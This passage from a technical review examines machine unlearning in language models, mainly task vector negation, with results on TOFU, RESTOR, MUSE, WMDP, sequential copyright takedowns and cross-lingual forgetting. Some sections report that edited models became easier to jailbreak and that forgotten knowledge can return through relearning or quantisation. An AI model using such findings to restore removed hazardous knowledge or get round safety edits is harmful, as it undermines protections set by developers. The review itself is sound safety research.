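| Source of the vectors | Forgotten | Recovery | Retained | Utility | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
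| Retrained reference (no edit) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Instruction-tuned checkpoint | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| The same, without the retain vector | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Base model | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Full model | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Some of the retain vector's apparent benefit comes from the scaling coefficient. The search yielded λ = 1.5 with the retain vector and λ = 1 without it, so the edit without it also subtracted less. The retain vector seems to work mainly by allowing a larger subtraction. Its effect was smaller on a model with 8 billion parameters, where it raised forget quality from 0.03 to 0.24 and the retained score from 0.93 to 0.97.

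The revised version reversed the ranking on forget quality. On the 1-billion-parameter model, the full-model vector scored 0.86, compared with 0.28 for the instruction-tuned checkpoint and 0.02 for the base model. But its retained score was only 0.46, compared with 0.85 and 0.87 for the other two. RMU had the best forget quality of the compared methods, 0.94, but its recovery score was just 0.10 because the resulting model often refuses to answer questions about the forgotten authors.

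Forget quality compares only truth ratios on the forget questions. As λ grows, those ratios may pass through the retrained model's range before the model over-forgets. An edit that stops in that range passes the test, regardless of how it affects answers about the retained authors. The revised version leaves forget quality out of its main comparisons with other methods and chooses λ and β with a combined score that gives extra weight to recovery, utility and extraction strength. This score is a better criterion, but a developer with a real unlearning request couldn't compute it, because recovery requires the retrained model's answers.

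### Bringing back overwritten knowledge

*RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether unlearning can restore the correct answers a model gave before it was trained on false facts about real people. The benchmark has 1,051 facts about 50 people. GPT-4 wrote 3,000 passages with five false facts in each, so every false fact appears about 60 times. The unlearning method receives these passages but no correct information about the people.

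In one example, the original model gave Nelson Mandela's occupation as "politician", and the corrupted model gave it as "musician". After gradient ascent the model said "writer", so the answer had changed but was still wrong. In one of the main settings, gradient ascent restored only 21% of the answers that the corruption had spoiled and replaced 66% with new errors, while NPO restored 73%.

MSA did well on this benchmark without a retain vector. The table gives accuracy on the questions. Its first row comes from the June 2025 version and the others come from the revision.

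| Model | Corrupted | Vector from full model | Vector from earlier checkpoint | Never corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 32.1% | 35.3% | 46.1% | 46.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 44.5% | 64.0% | 64.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 37.6% | 38.5% | 47.8% | 49.8% |

On the Llama model, the vector computed from the earlier checkpoint recovered 96% of the lost accuracy, while the one computed from the full model recovered 1%. This is the strongest evidence for MSA. A model can't score well on this measure by refusing to answer or by losing its knowledge of the topic.

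RESTOR may be unusually favourable to subtraction, though. When the original RESTOR study planted false facts about only 25 of the people, accuracy on questions about them fell from 66.3% to 48.7%, but accuracy on questions about the other 25 fell almost as far, from 65.0% to 50.3%. The corruption evidently changed how the model answered whole types of question, such as those about occupations. A shift shared by hundreds of answers should be easier to capture in one vector than a collection of separate facts.

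The comparison with other methods also depends on the setup. In the original study, NPO brought corrupted Llama-3 models back to within a few points of their accuracy before corruption, but in the MSA experiments it reached 48.5% on Llama-3.1-8B and made OLMo worse. One difference is that the original study confined both the corruption and the unlearning to low-rank adapters of the same kind, so both changed the same parameters.

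The original study also tested a messier kind of corruption, which replaced common names in about 3,100 encyclopaedia passages with the names of five celebrities. A biography of Beyoncé, for example, credited the oceanographer Jacques Cousteau with her Grammy awards. Accuracy on the five celebrities fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and none of the methods tested (gradient ascent, NPO and a third method) raised it above 32.4%. Those tests did not include task vectors, and the MSA results cover only the planted facts.

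### How old the checkpoint can be

OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, comes with checkpoints saved throughout pre-training, so Rezaei and colleagues could compute vectors from progressively earlier checkpoints of one model. In the first version of the experiment, they took OLMo-2-1B after 3,985 billion tokens of pre-training, trained it on the TOFU authors and then removed a tenth of them.

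| Tokens seen by the checkpoint | Forgotten | Recovery | Retained | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,964 billion | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| 3,146 billion | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 2,098 billion | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,049 billion | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 210 billion | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 2.8 × 10⁻²⁰ |

When the vector stops working depends on the measure. Forget quality fails somewhere between 3,146 and 2,098 billion tokens. The judged scores decline slowly down to 1,049 billion and then collapse, and at 210 billion the edit leaves most of the knowledge in place. A larger subtraction apparently would not have helped at that checkpoint, because the search covered values of λ up to 3 and selected 1.5.

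The revised version used OLMo-2-7B and three benchmarks. All scores except RESTOR accuracy run from 0 to 1, and the last column measures the model's knowledge of the books it should not forget.

| Tokens seen by the checkpoint | TOFU forgotten | TOFU retained | RESTOR accuracy | Retained books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 0.78 | 0.64 | 45.7% | 0.51 |
| 2,207 billion | 0.76 | 0.85 | 46.2% | 0.45 |
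| 3,691 billion | 0.83 | 0.85 | 47.3% | 0.63 |
| 3,859 billion | 0.82 | 0.83 | 47.6% | 0.59 |
| Last before the forget set | 0.84 | 0.82 | 47.8% | 0.65 |
| Retrained reference | 0.99 | 1.00 | 49.8% | 0.67 |

Here the vector from the oldest checkpoint failed in the opposite way. It removed nearly as much of the target knowledge as the others but far more knowledge of the retained authors. On the book data, the vectors from both older checkpoints removed a lot of retained knowledge. The checkpoint's age hardly affected results on RESTOR, which Rezaei and colleagues attribute to misinformation producing a very distinctive vector.

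*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) suggests a reason for these failures. It also used OLMo 2 7B checkpoints, but added skills by fine-tuning one checkpoint and applying the weight change to another. This worked best when the two checkpoints were close together in a linearly connected region, meaning that the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. MSA also transfers a weight change from an older checkpoint to a newer model, but subtracts it. If the model has moved out of that region since the checkpoint, the vector describes how the old weights change to learn the forget set, which may differ from how the current weights would change.

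### Whether the checkpoint fixes the direction or the length

A vector from the full model could be worse because it is too short or because it points the wrong way. If it were only too short, a larger λ would compensate. In the two-weight model, the vectors from the two starting points differed only in length, since both lay along (1, 1).

Length does seem to be part of the problem in real models. The first version's search on TOFU chose λ = 3 for the full-model vector, the largest value it tried, and 1.5 for the vectors from earlier checkpoints. The revised results show that length can't be the whole problem:

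| Model and share of authors forgotten | Source of the vectors | Forgotten | Retained | Forget extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, 10% | Full model | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| | Last earlier checkpoint | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 5% | Full model | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| | Instruction-tuned checkpoint | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 10% | Full model | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
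| | Instruction-tuned checkpoint | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.06 |

On OLMo, the two edits did equal damage to answers about the retained authors, but the full-model vector produced much less forgetting. Raising λ would have increased the forgetting and, almost certainly, the damage. In the 5% case, the full-model vector produced less forgetting and did more damage. In the last case, it was long enough to push the model slightly past the reference's forgetting score of 0.82, but the model lost more than half of the retained answers. A clean checkpoint therefore improves the edit's direction as well as its length.

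The retain vector may account for some of that improvement. The full model has already learned the retained authors, so further training on them produces a weak retain vector too, and the search covered β for both starting points. On RESTOR, however, neither edit used a retain vector, and the earlier checkpoint still did much better. In the first version's RESTOR search, the full-model vector did best at λ = 1.5 although the search also included λ = 2, so scaling it up further did not help. Measuring the angle between the two forget vectors, and comparing them at equal length, would test the explanation more directly.

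The Books task from MUSE also supports this. Subtracting a full-model vector had almost no effect in the original MUSE experiments, but when Rezaei and colleagues did so on OLMo-2-7B, verbatim overlap fell from 0.49 to 0.13, below the reference's 0.17. The starting point alone therefore can't explain the null result in MUSE. However, the edit also lowered knowledge of the retained books from 0.62 to 0.48, and privacy leakage was still −84, so a membership test could easily identify the text that the model no longer recited. When the vector was computed from the last earlier checkpoint, retained knowledge was 0.65 and leakage was +15, which is outside the accepted range of 5 points but much closer to zero.

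Starting from a clean checkpoint doesn't help every kind of unlearning. Rezaei and colleagues ran NPO on the instruction-tuned model and applied the resulting weight change to the full model. The retained score was 0.71, compared with 0.92 when they ran NPO on the full model directly. This is likely because the instruction-tuned model never learned the forget set, so NPO has nothing to unlearn and mostly damages general abilities. With ordinary fine-tuning, the same checkpoint does learn something new, and it resembles what the full model learned later.

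Computing the vector from a clean checkpoint also does not remove the overlap between forget and retain data. Cai and colleagues still found heavy over-forgetting with a vector computed from the original model. Halving the vector, which changes only its length, reduced the damage. Sparing particular weights or adding a retain vector changes its direction, but both methods need retain data.

### Who has a clean checkpoint

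A clean checkpoint is easy to find in the benchmarks because the forget data is introduced during fine-tuning or late in training. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded Llama model on customer records also has a clean checkpoint, the model it downloaded. Developers who pre-train their own models usually save checkpoints in case of crashes, but only a few open model families, such as OLMo and Pythia, have public ones. Keeping checkpoints also complicates erasure, because every checkpoint saved after the model trained on the forget data contains that data's influence too.

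Someone with a recent clean checkpoint could also retrain from it without the forget set. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) makes this an unlearning method with mathematical guarantees, and shows how to reconstruct a missing checkpoint by undoing the training steps one at a time. Retraining on trillions of tokens would be impractical, but for a company with a small fine-tuning set, retraining from the downloaded model may be feasible and produces the reference model itself. MSA is most useful when a lot of training came after the checkpoint, because it doesn't repeat that training.

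Rezaei and colleagues ran a small test of that situation. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on the TOFU authors and then on about 20 million tokens of ordinary web text. A vector computed from the instruction-tuned checkpoint still worked, with a forget quality of 0.70. A vector computed from the checkpoint taken after the TOFU training but before the web text scored 1.1 × 10⁻⁹. However, the web text had made the task easier, because even before any negation it had lowered extraction of the forget answers to 0.19, compared with 0.87 for a model just trained on the authors.

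In a second test, the model was trained on data about the authors twice, with the web text in between. The two checkpoints from before the first exposure again passed the forget quality test, with values of 0.37 and 0.64, while all three later checkpoints failed.

Neither test reproduces the harder case of data spread through pre-training. The last clean checkpoint is then the one before the first copy, which may be far too old. If 50 copies of a news story were scattered at random through the 3,985 billion tokens of OLMo-2-1B's training, the chance of at least one falling within the first 210 billion would be about 93%, and a vector computed from the checkpoint at 210 billion tokens left most of the TOFU knowledge intact. To find the last clean checkpoint, the developer would need a record of when each document appeared in training, which Rezaei and colleagues urge developers to keep.

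The order of training matters even when the forget set is known exactly. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that the result of a method that uses only the forget set can depend on the model's training path, so no such method can match retraining in every case. In its experiments, gradient ascent had different effects on four models fine-tuned from the same base. The analysis does not cover methods that use retain data, so it would not apply to MSA with a retain vector. A saved checkpoint provides some information about only one point on the training path.

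A developer with no recent clean checkpoint could use one that was trained on the data only once or twice. In the repeated-exposure test, the checkpoint saved after one round of TOFU and the web text gave a recovery score of 0.35 and a retained score of 0.89, almost the same as the clean instruction-tuned checkpoint's 0.38 and 0.89. Its forgetting score was lower, at 0.67 compared with 0.76, and its forget quality was 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. Later training had probably erased some of what the model had learned about the TOFU authors, which would give fine-tuning more to relearn and the vector a clearer direction.

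## Studies on copyrighted books, private records and hazardous knowledge

The negation results on TOFU and MUSE cover a single deletion of material that the model had recently learned in fine-tuning. Studies closer to practical use add complications such as takedown requests that keep arriving, users who ask in another language, and dangerous knowledge learned throughout pre-training. All of these studies edited openly downloadable models in experiments, and none reports on negation in a product that people were using.

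### Removing books one after another

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, simulated a series of copyright takedown requests. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for one epoch on ten public-domain books from Project Gutenberg, including *Pride and Prejudice* and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, as stand-ins for copyrighted works. They then removed one book per request, up to ten books for Llama and six for Mistral.

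For plain negation, they fine-tuned the current model on the book with a low-rank adapter and subtracted the whole change (λ = 1). Each request started from the model that the previous one had left behind:

θ_t = θ_(t−1) − (θ_ft − θ_(t−1))

The study measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, where guessing scores about 25%. The table compares plain negation with Stable Sequential Unlearning (SSU), the method the study proposes.

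| Books removed | Llama, negation | Llama, SSU | Mistral, negation | Mistral, SSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.2% | 66.2% | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| 1 | 66.2% | 66.3% | 60.2% | 60.5% |
| 2 | 58.5% | 65.2% | 59.4% | 60.3% |
| 4 | 49.8% | 64.3% | 55.8% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 48.9% | 64.3% | 0.0% | 60.0% |
| 6 | 31.2% | 63.0% | 0.0% | 59.8% |
| 8 | 35.2% | 62.6% | – | – |
| 10 | 0.0% | 60.2% | – | – |

A single negation did no visible harm, but by the sixth request Llama had lost more than half of its MMLU score, and from the ninth it scored zero. Random guessing would score higher, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable answers. This happened even though Dou and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth of its earlier value after the fifth book.

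Much of the decline would not have shown up in a test of conversation quality. On MT-Bench, which scores a model's replies out of 10, Llama got 8.1 after unlearning six books, compared with 8.2 before any edit. Mistral's decline was slightly easier to see coming, as its score fell from 7.5 to 6.5 after four books before dropping to 1.0 after the fifth.

The collapse likely happens because the damage compounds. All the books are English prose, so fine-tuning on any of them also trains the model in ordinary English. Suppose an edit has left a weight at distance d from its best value for English, and fine-tuning on the next book moves it a fraction c of the way there. The task vector then has length cd, and subtracting it leaves the weight at distance (1 + c)d. After n requests, the distance is (1 + c)ⁿd. With c = 0.5, ten requests multiply the distance by about 58.

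A single negation avoids this exponential growth, which is its main advantage over gradient ascent, but a chain of negations brings it back. If the developer instead computed all ten vectors from one saved checkpoint, the damage would grow linearly, and the same calculation would give a factor of 6. Dou and colleagues don't include that variant in their comparison.

SSU still subtracts each vector in full but changes how the copy trains. It adds a second loss, counted half as much as the ordinary one, that pairs the opening of each passage with the continuation of a different passage. A mask also limits each update to the weights with unusually large gradients on the book. When Dou and colleagues removed the mask, general ability declined faster, although the model also reproduced less of the books. When they removed the mismatched passages, the model kept more of the books' wording and did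 slightly better on the general tests. SSU's stability therefore comes mainly from the mask, which is plausible because weights that the mask excludes can't accumulate damage.

SSU preserved more than plain negation but forgot hardly any more. Dou and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens of a passage and used ROUGE-L to compare its continuation with the next 100 tokens of the original. Averaged over the first eight removals, the overlap for the book being removed was 0.156 before unlearning, 0.147 after plain negation and 0.146 after SSU.

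Those numbers also show that the models had little to forget. They had scored 0.138 (Llama) and 0.149 (Mistral) on a sample from 100 other books outside the fine-tuning data. One epoch had evidently not made Llama memorise much, whereas the full model in MUSE could reproduce the Harry Potter novels almost word for word. The experiment is good evidence that repeated subtraction severely damages a model, but weak evidence about whether either method can remove a book that the model has memorised. It also lacks a retrained reference model, and these famous books were very probably in the pre-training data as well.

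Dou and colleagues also found that, with every unlearning method they tested, the model's output regained part of its overlap with some earlier books as the model unlearned later ones. A developer would therefore have to recheck old deletions after each new one.

### Subtraction for private data

Research on private data has mostly used substitutes for personal records. *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2024) gives privacy law as one motive for its subtraction method, UNLEARN, but the first tests removed skills such as arithmetic from Llama 2 70B.

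UNLEARN replaces the pre-trained weights with random ones and trains the network on the unwanted task one layer at a time. Each trained layer is a low-rank matrix T. Unlike plain negation, UNLEARN subtracts T itself from the corresponding matrix in the original model.

This choice is surprising because a network trained from random weights may order its hidden units differently from the original model. Lizzo and Heck still report selective forgetting.

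The other difference is a step that protects related tasks. The method trains a second matrix on a task that the model should keep and breaks both matrices into their main directions, called singular vectors. From each direction v of the unwanted task, it removes the parts that lie along the directions u_j of the related one:

v′ = v − Σ [(v·u_j) / (u_j·u_j)] u_j

The method then rebuilds the matrix from the remaining directions and subtracts it. In the two-weight model, the same operation removes (1, 0) from (1, 1) and leaves (0, 1), which is the correct edit.

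The table gives scores out of 100, first for the task to remove and then for the related task. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and the other two named datasets test question answering.

| Task to remove / related task | Before | Subtraction only | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K / arithmetic | 48.3 / 99.1 | 1.7 / 63.3 | 8.7 / 95.6 |
| Arithmetic / GSM8K | 99.1 / 48.3 | 2.8 / 8.7 | 82.5 / 46.1 |
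| NarrativeQA / NaturalQuestions | 77.8 / 68.0 | 11.8 / 26.3 | 13.5 / 62.8 |
| NaturalQuestions / NarrativeQA | 68.0 / 77.8 | 14.2 / 41.9 | 14.7 / 70.3 |

In three of the four cases, protection preserved most of the model's performance on the related task and barely weakened forgetting. It failed when the task to remove was arithmetic. Lizzo and Heck suggest that the directions for arithmetic lie almost entirely within those for GSM8K, so removing the shared part leaves almost nothing to subtract. No edit could fully succeed here, because solving word problems requires arithmetic. Personal data could raise the same problem if nearly everything in one person's record also appears in records the model should keep.

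#### The same facts in another language

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, tested UNLEARN on data closer to personal records. They used a translated version of TOFU, which describes invented authors, in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, with Hindi and Chinese also written in Latin letters. Bilingual reviewers accepted between 93% and 99% of the sampled translations in each language.

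The researchers used text in one language to unlearn 10% of the authors, then asked about those same authors in the other languages. The table gives forget quality for Llama 3 8B. The researchers counted a p-value above 0.1 as successful forgetting, which is stricter than the usual 0.05.

| Language of the questions | Before | After unlearning in English | After unlearning in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
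| English | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.26 | 0.0017 |
| Spanish | 4.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.20 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Italian | 8.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.25 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Hindi, native script | 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 7.9 × 10⁻¹² | 0.17 | 0.09 |

After unlearning in English, the model passed in every language except native-script Hindi, and after unlearning in Hindi, it passed only in native-script Hindi. A company that checked a deletion only in the language of the request could miss a failure in another language. Lizzo and Heck conclude that passing one fixed benchmark is not enough to support a privacy claim, and that developers should also test paraphrases, translations and deliberate attacks.

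The failure in Hindi after unlearning in English is ambiguous. The p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁶ to 0.04, so most of the effect carried over. The remaining gap may also come from damage to the model rather than leftover knowledge, since model utility in native-script Hindi fell from 0.41 to 0.28, a loss of 31%. Unlearning in Hindi gives stronger evidence that forgetting can fail to transfer, since several p-values remain tiny.

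A second problem, which the study discusses less, is the loss of utility in other languages. Unlearning in English reduced utility by only 3% in English, but by 14% in Spanish, 15% in Italian and 22% in Hindi written in Latin letters. An evaluation only in English would have missed most of this loss and some of the remaining knowledge.

Lizzo and Heck explain the pattern by dividing the weight directions for a fact into a part that all the languages share and a smaller part specific to each language. Subtracting the shared part caused forgetting in every language, while subtracting a language-specific part mainly affected that language. This suggests that a developer could build a better vector by using versions of the text to be forgotten in several languages.

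These experiments don't include plain negation, so they don't test whether a task vector computed from English text has the same gaps. Lizzo and Heck also caution that real personal information from pre-training may be stored differently from invented facts learned in fine-tuning.

### Making a model stop giving harmful answers

Harmful behaviour requires concept-level unlearning because it can't be traced to a specific list of documents. In *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) used harmful questions and answers from a safety dataset as the forget set, whether or not the model had trained on them. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model to give the harmful answers, then subtracted the full change in weights from the original model.

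Plain negation left much of the behaviour in place. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged a reply harmful. Unseen prompts are those outside the forget set. Liu and colleagues propose the SKU (Selective Knowledge negation Unlearning) method.

| Model and prompts | Original | Plain negation | SKU | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B, forget set | 54% | 29.5% | 3% | 1% |
| OPT-2.7B, unseen | 58% | 23.5% | 4% | 1% |
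| Llama-2-7B, forget set | 57% | 35% | 3% | 2% |
| Llama-2-7B, unseen | 55% | 39% | 3.5% | 1% |
| Llama-2-13B, forget set | 55.5% | 37% | 3% | 1% |
| Llama-2-13B, unseen | 56.5% | 38% | 4% | 1% |

Gradient ascent had the lowest rates only because it ruined the models. Their perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, exceeded 1,000 on harmless prompts, compared with about 20 to 32 for the original models. Plain negation also noticeably damaged Llama-2-7B, raising its perplexity from 19.8 to 72.2, and still produced too little forgetting in that model.

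SKU keeps the subtraction and trains the copy with three losses:

1. The copy learns the harmful answer to each harmful question, as in plain negation.
2. It also learns to answer each question with harmful replies that belong to other questions.
3. On harmless prompts, a third loss pushes its predictions away from those of the original model. Liu and colleagues expect the subtraction to reverse this push and so protect ordinary answers.

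The mismatched replies account for most of the improvement. Without them, the harmful rate on the forget set was 25.5% for OPT, 28.5% for Llama-2-7B and 34.5% for Llama-2-13B, not much better than plain negation. A copy trained on matched pairs can learn specific answers to specific questions, whereas one trained on mismatched pairs has to learn to give harmful replies to any question, and the resulting vector may capture this general tendency. This would also explain why SKU works almost as well on unseen prompts.

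The rationale for the third loss is doubtful. Two models' predictions diverge least when the models are identical, so a small weight change in either direction increases the divergence by about the same amount. If training pushes the copy's predictions away from the original's, subtracting that change should push the edited model's predictions about as far away. The update rule printed in the paper has the opposite sign from the description and would instead keep the copy close to the original. This would protect harmless answers more simply, because the vector would have little effect on them. Whichever version Liu and colleagues ran, the loss helped, since removing it raised perplexity on harmless prompts from 24.9 to 30.5 on Llama-2-7B.

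The evidence that SKU preserves ordinary answers is weaker than the evidence that it reduces harmful ones. On OPT, SKU lowered perplexity from 31.5 to 25.5, an improvement that would not be expected from an edit that only preserved ability. On Llama-2-7B, both SKU and plain negation changed the model's harmless replies a great deal, as measured by BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity in meaning to the original model's replies. SKU scored −1.21 and plain negation −1.34, compared with 0.85 for the unedited model.

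The comparison also fixes λ at 1 for both methods. Training on additional losses may produce a longer vector, so some of SKU's advantage could come from that extra length. Liu and colleagues tested only direct questions and left jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) to later work. A model that doesn't give a harmful answer may still retain the information, so a harmful rate of 3% measures only the model's behaviour.

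### Hazardous knowledge on WMDP

WMDP tests a model's knowledge of topics related to dangerous capabilities, rather than its willingness to help. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. *ICCU* (2026) points out that models already have this knowledge from pre-training, so researchers apply unlearning directly to an off-the-shelf model.

Success is hard to define because a retrained reference model would require a new pre-training run. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses 25%, the score from guessing, in place of the retrained model's score, and notes that a retrained model would probably score higher. General knowledge of biology should help it rule out some wrong answers. A score near 25% is therefore a good sign only if the unlearned model has kept its general abilities.

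*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) tested plain negation on the biology questions with two models. The study used the MUSE recipe and computed the vector from the model being edited. Its forget set combined paraphrased WMDP biology questions with prompts from two collections of harmful requests.

| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B** | | |
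| Unedited | 48.9% | 41.8% |
| Negation | 48.3% | 42.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.2% | 23.2% |
| **Ministral-8B** | | |
| Unedited | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Negation | 62.8% | 53.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 22.9% |

Negation had almost no effect on Llama-2. After negation, Ministral did better on the hazardous questions and worse on general ones, the reverse of what unlearning should achieve. Negation was also the slowest method tested on both models, taking about six hours on Llama-2 and nearly five on Ministral.

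The rise on Ministral may come from an implementation error. Yan and colleagues define negation with λ = 1 but list a coefficient of 512, the same implausible value that appears in MUSE. Their edited models were also easier to jailbreak. The success rate of multi-turn attacks rose from 18% to 39% on Ministral and from 24% to 40% on Llama-2. One would expect both higher biology scores and more harmful replies if the vector had been added instead of subtracted.

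The evidence for a sign error isn't conclusive, because the biology score on Llama-2 barely moved. A different unlearning method, which trains the model to refuse harmful requests, also raised the score on Ministral, to 58.4%. Still, the sign and scale need checking before anyone concludes that subtraction can strengthen hazardous knowledge.

*RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared several other methods on Zephyr-7B. Gradient ascent lowered the biology score from 63.7% to 27.3%, but it also lowered the MMLU score from 58.1% to 27.0%, so the model lost most of its general knowledge along with the hazardous knowledge.

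In the same study, RMU edited Zephyr more selectively, lowering the biology score to 28.6% and the cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 26.6%, while MMLU fell only to 56.5%. Unlike plain negation, RMU uses retain data to keep the model's activations on ordinary text close to their original values. This is useful because virology and ordinary biology share vocabulary and concepts.

A model can score well on MMLU and still be damaged close to the forgotten topic. Ling and colleagues placed a WMDP question before an ordinary MMLU question and scored only the answer to the ordinary one. The unedited Zephyr model got 55.9% right, compared with 29.5% after RMU. In one example, the RMU model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but produced gibberish when the same question followed a preface about biosecurity. A biology student or a safety reviewer could easily write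 such a prompt, so tests of negation on hazardous knowledge need harmless questions in prompts that mention the forgotten topic, as well as a general exam.

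## Tests of whether the forgotten knowledge comes back

Relearning tests check whether an edit removed knowledge or only suppressed it by training the edited model briefly and measuring what returns. The result depends heavily on the data used for that training.

### How a relearning test works

Tests on language models follow a design that Deeb and Roger published in 2024. The tester splits the forget set into two parts, T and V, so that knowing the facts in T barely helps in guessing those in V. After the developer has applied unlearning to both parts, the tester trains the model on T alone and measures its accuracy on V. This training doesn't include the answers in V, so a large improvement on V probably comes from knowledge still in the weights. On TOFU, T and V would need to cover different authors, because one fact about an author, such as a birthplace, makes others easier to guess.

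Other tests train the model on the retain set or unrelated text, with none of the forget set. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) showed early on that training on harmless data can bring back supposedly forgotten knowledge in language models.

Some relearning tests hold out none of the forgotten data. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), for example, the relearning phase uses all the data that the model has unlearned so far. Almost any model can learn material it trains on, so testers can conclude little from the final score unless they also check how quickly the model reached it.

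Even with held-out items, the tester needs a comparison model that never knew the facts. Suppose an unlearned model's accuracy on V rises from 30% to 50%. If the retrained reference model makes the same gain from the same training, the training has probably taught something general, such as the format of the questions. If the reference only reaches 32%, about 18 of the 20 points came from knowledge that unlearning had left in the weights. The most informative figure is therefore

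excess recovery = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after relearning) − (reference model's accuracy on V after the same relearning)

*From Dormant to Deleted*, by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, defines unlearning as successful when relearning helps the unlearned model no more than it helps a model retrained without the forget set. Studies without such a retrained model can still report how much of the lost accuracy came back, but that share reflects both recovered and newly learned knowledge.

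### The few tests on negation itself

There is very little direct evidence on whether knowledge comes back after task vector negation. The four main relearning studies discussed below together cover more than 20 unlearning methods, but not this one.

In the most direct recovery test, a small one, Cai and colleagues quantised a model they had edited with PerTA, their version of negation with a separate coefficient for every weight. Quantisation saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a limited number of values. If an edit moved a weight by less than the gap between those values, the weight may round to the same value as it would have without the edit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can restore forgotten information in language models.

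The table gives averages over the three TOFU forget sets for the 1B model. The half-strength row shows plain negation with λ = 0.5 and no quantisation.

| Model | Forget extraction | Retain extraction | Model utility | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.726 | 0.737 | 0.599 | −11.8 |
| Retrained reference | 0.064 | 0.748 | 0.596 | 0.0 |
| PerTA-grad | 0.072 | 0.376 | 0.556 | −0.7 |
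| PerTA-grad, quantised | 0.095 | 0.421 | 0.560 | −1.3 |
| Half-strength negation | 0.096 | 0.439 | 0.565 | −1.8 |

Quantisation restored about 3.5% of the forget-set extraction that PerTA had removed and about 12% of the retain-set extraction that had been lost, so it seems to have weakened the edit as a whole. The quantised model's scores were close to those of half-strength negation.

Cai and colleagues conclude that quantisation has a limited effect on PerTA, which is fair for this one model. Their comparison doesn't support their claim that PerTA still outperforms other methods after quantisation, because the scores they list for those methods are the same as before quantisation. The comparison also uses unquantised scores for the reference model and omits plain negation.

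The effect of rounding on an edit is hard to predict from the edit's size. If the permitted values are 0.01 apart and an edit moves every weight by 0.001, about nine weights in ten will round to the same value as in the full model, and the tenth will move by the whole 0.01. The average movement is therefore unchanged, but noisier. Siddiqui and colleagues found that quantising image classifiers did not restore forget accuracy, which stayed the same until they had reduced the weights to about 8 bits, at which point the networks collapsed. They suspect that language models are more vulnerable because unlearning changes each of their many weights so little.

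Dou and colleagues' experiments come closest to a relearning result for plain negation. Some overlap with books unlearned earlier returned as the models unlearned later ones, but the models had memorised too little of the books for the effect to be clear.

### Image classifiers that recover without seeing the forgotten images

The clearest relearning results come from image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain for comparison. Siddiqui and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then used several methods to unlearn 500 pictures of aeroplanes. They chose atypical pictures, which a network usually gets wrong unless it has trained on them.

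After unlearning, accuracy on the pictures in the forget set was around 50%, close to that of a network retrained without them. The researchers then trained the unlearned networks on the retain set alone, which contains none of the forgotten pictures. With several methods, forget accuracy rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained network stayed just below 50% after the same training. The methods that failed this badly included random relabelling and SCRUB, which pushes the network's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones while keeping its other predictions the same.

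The test had to use atypical pictures because a retrained network classifies typical aeroplanes correctly anyway, so a high score on them after relearning would not be evidence of leftover memory. Most randomly chosen pictures are also typical, which limits what a relearning test could show on the random CIFAR-10 sample that Kim and colleagues used for negation. The retrained network already scored 94.8% on that forget set.

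The effect was weaker when the researchers replaced the retain set with new pictures of the same kind. It therefore depends partly on reusing pictures the network was already trained on, and not only on further training on the task.

#### The same effect in the two-weight model

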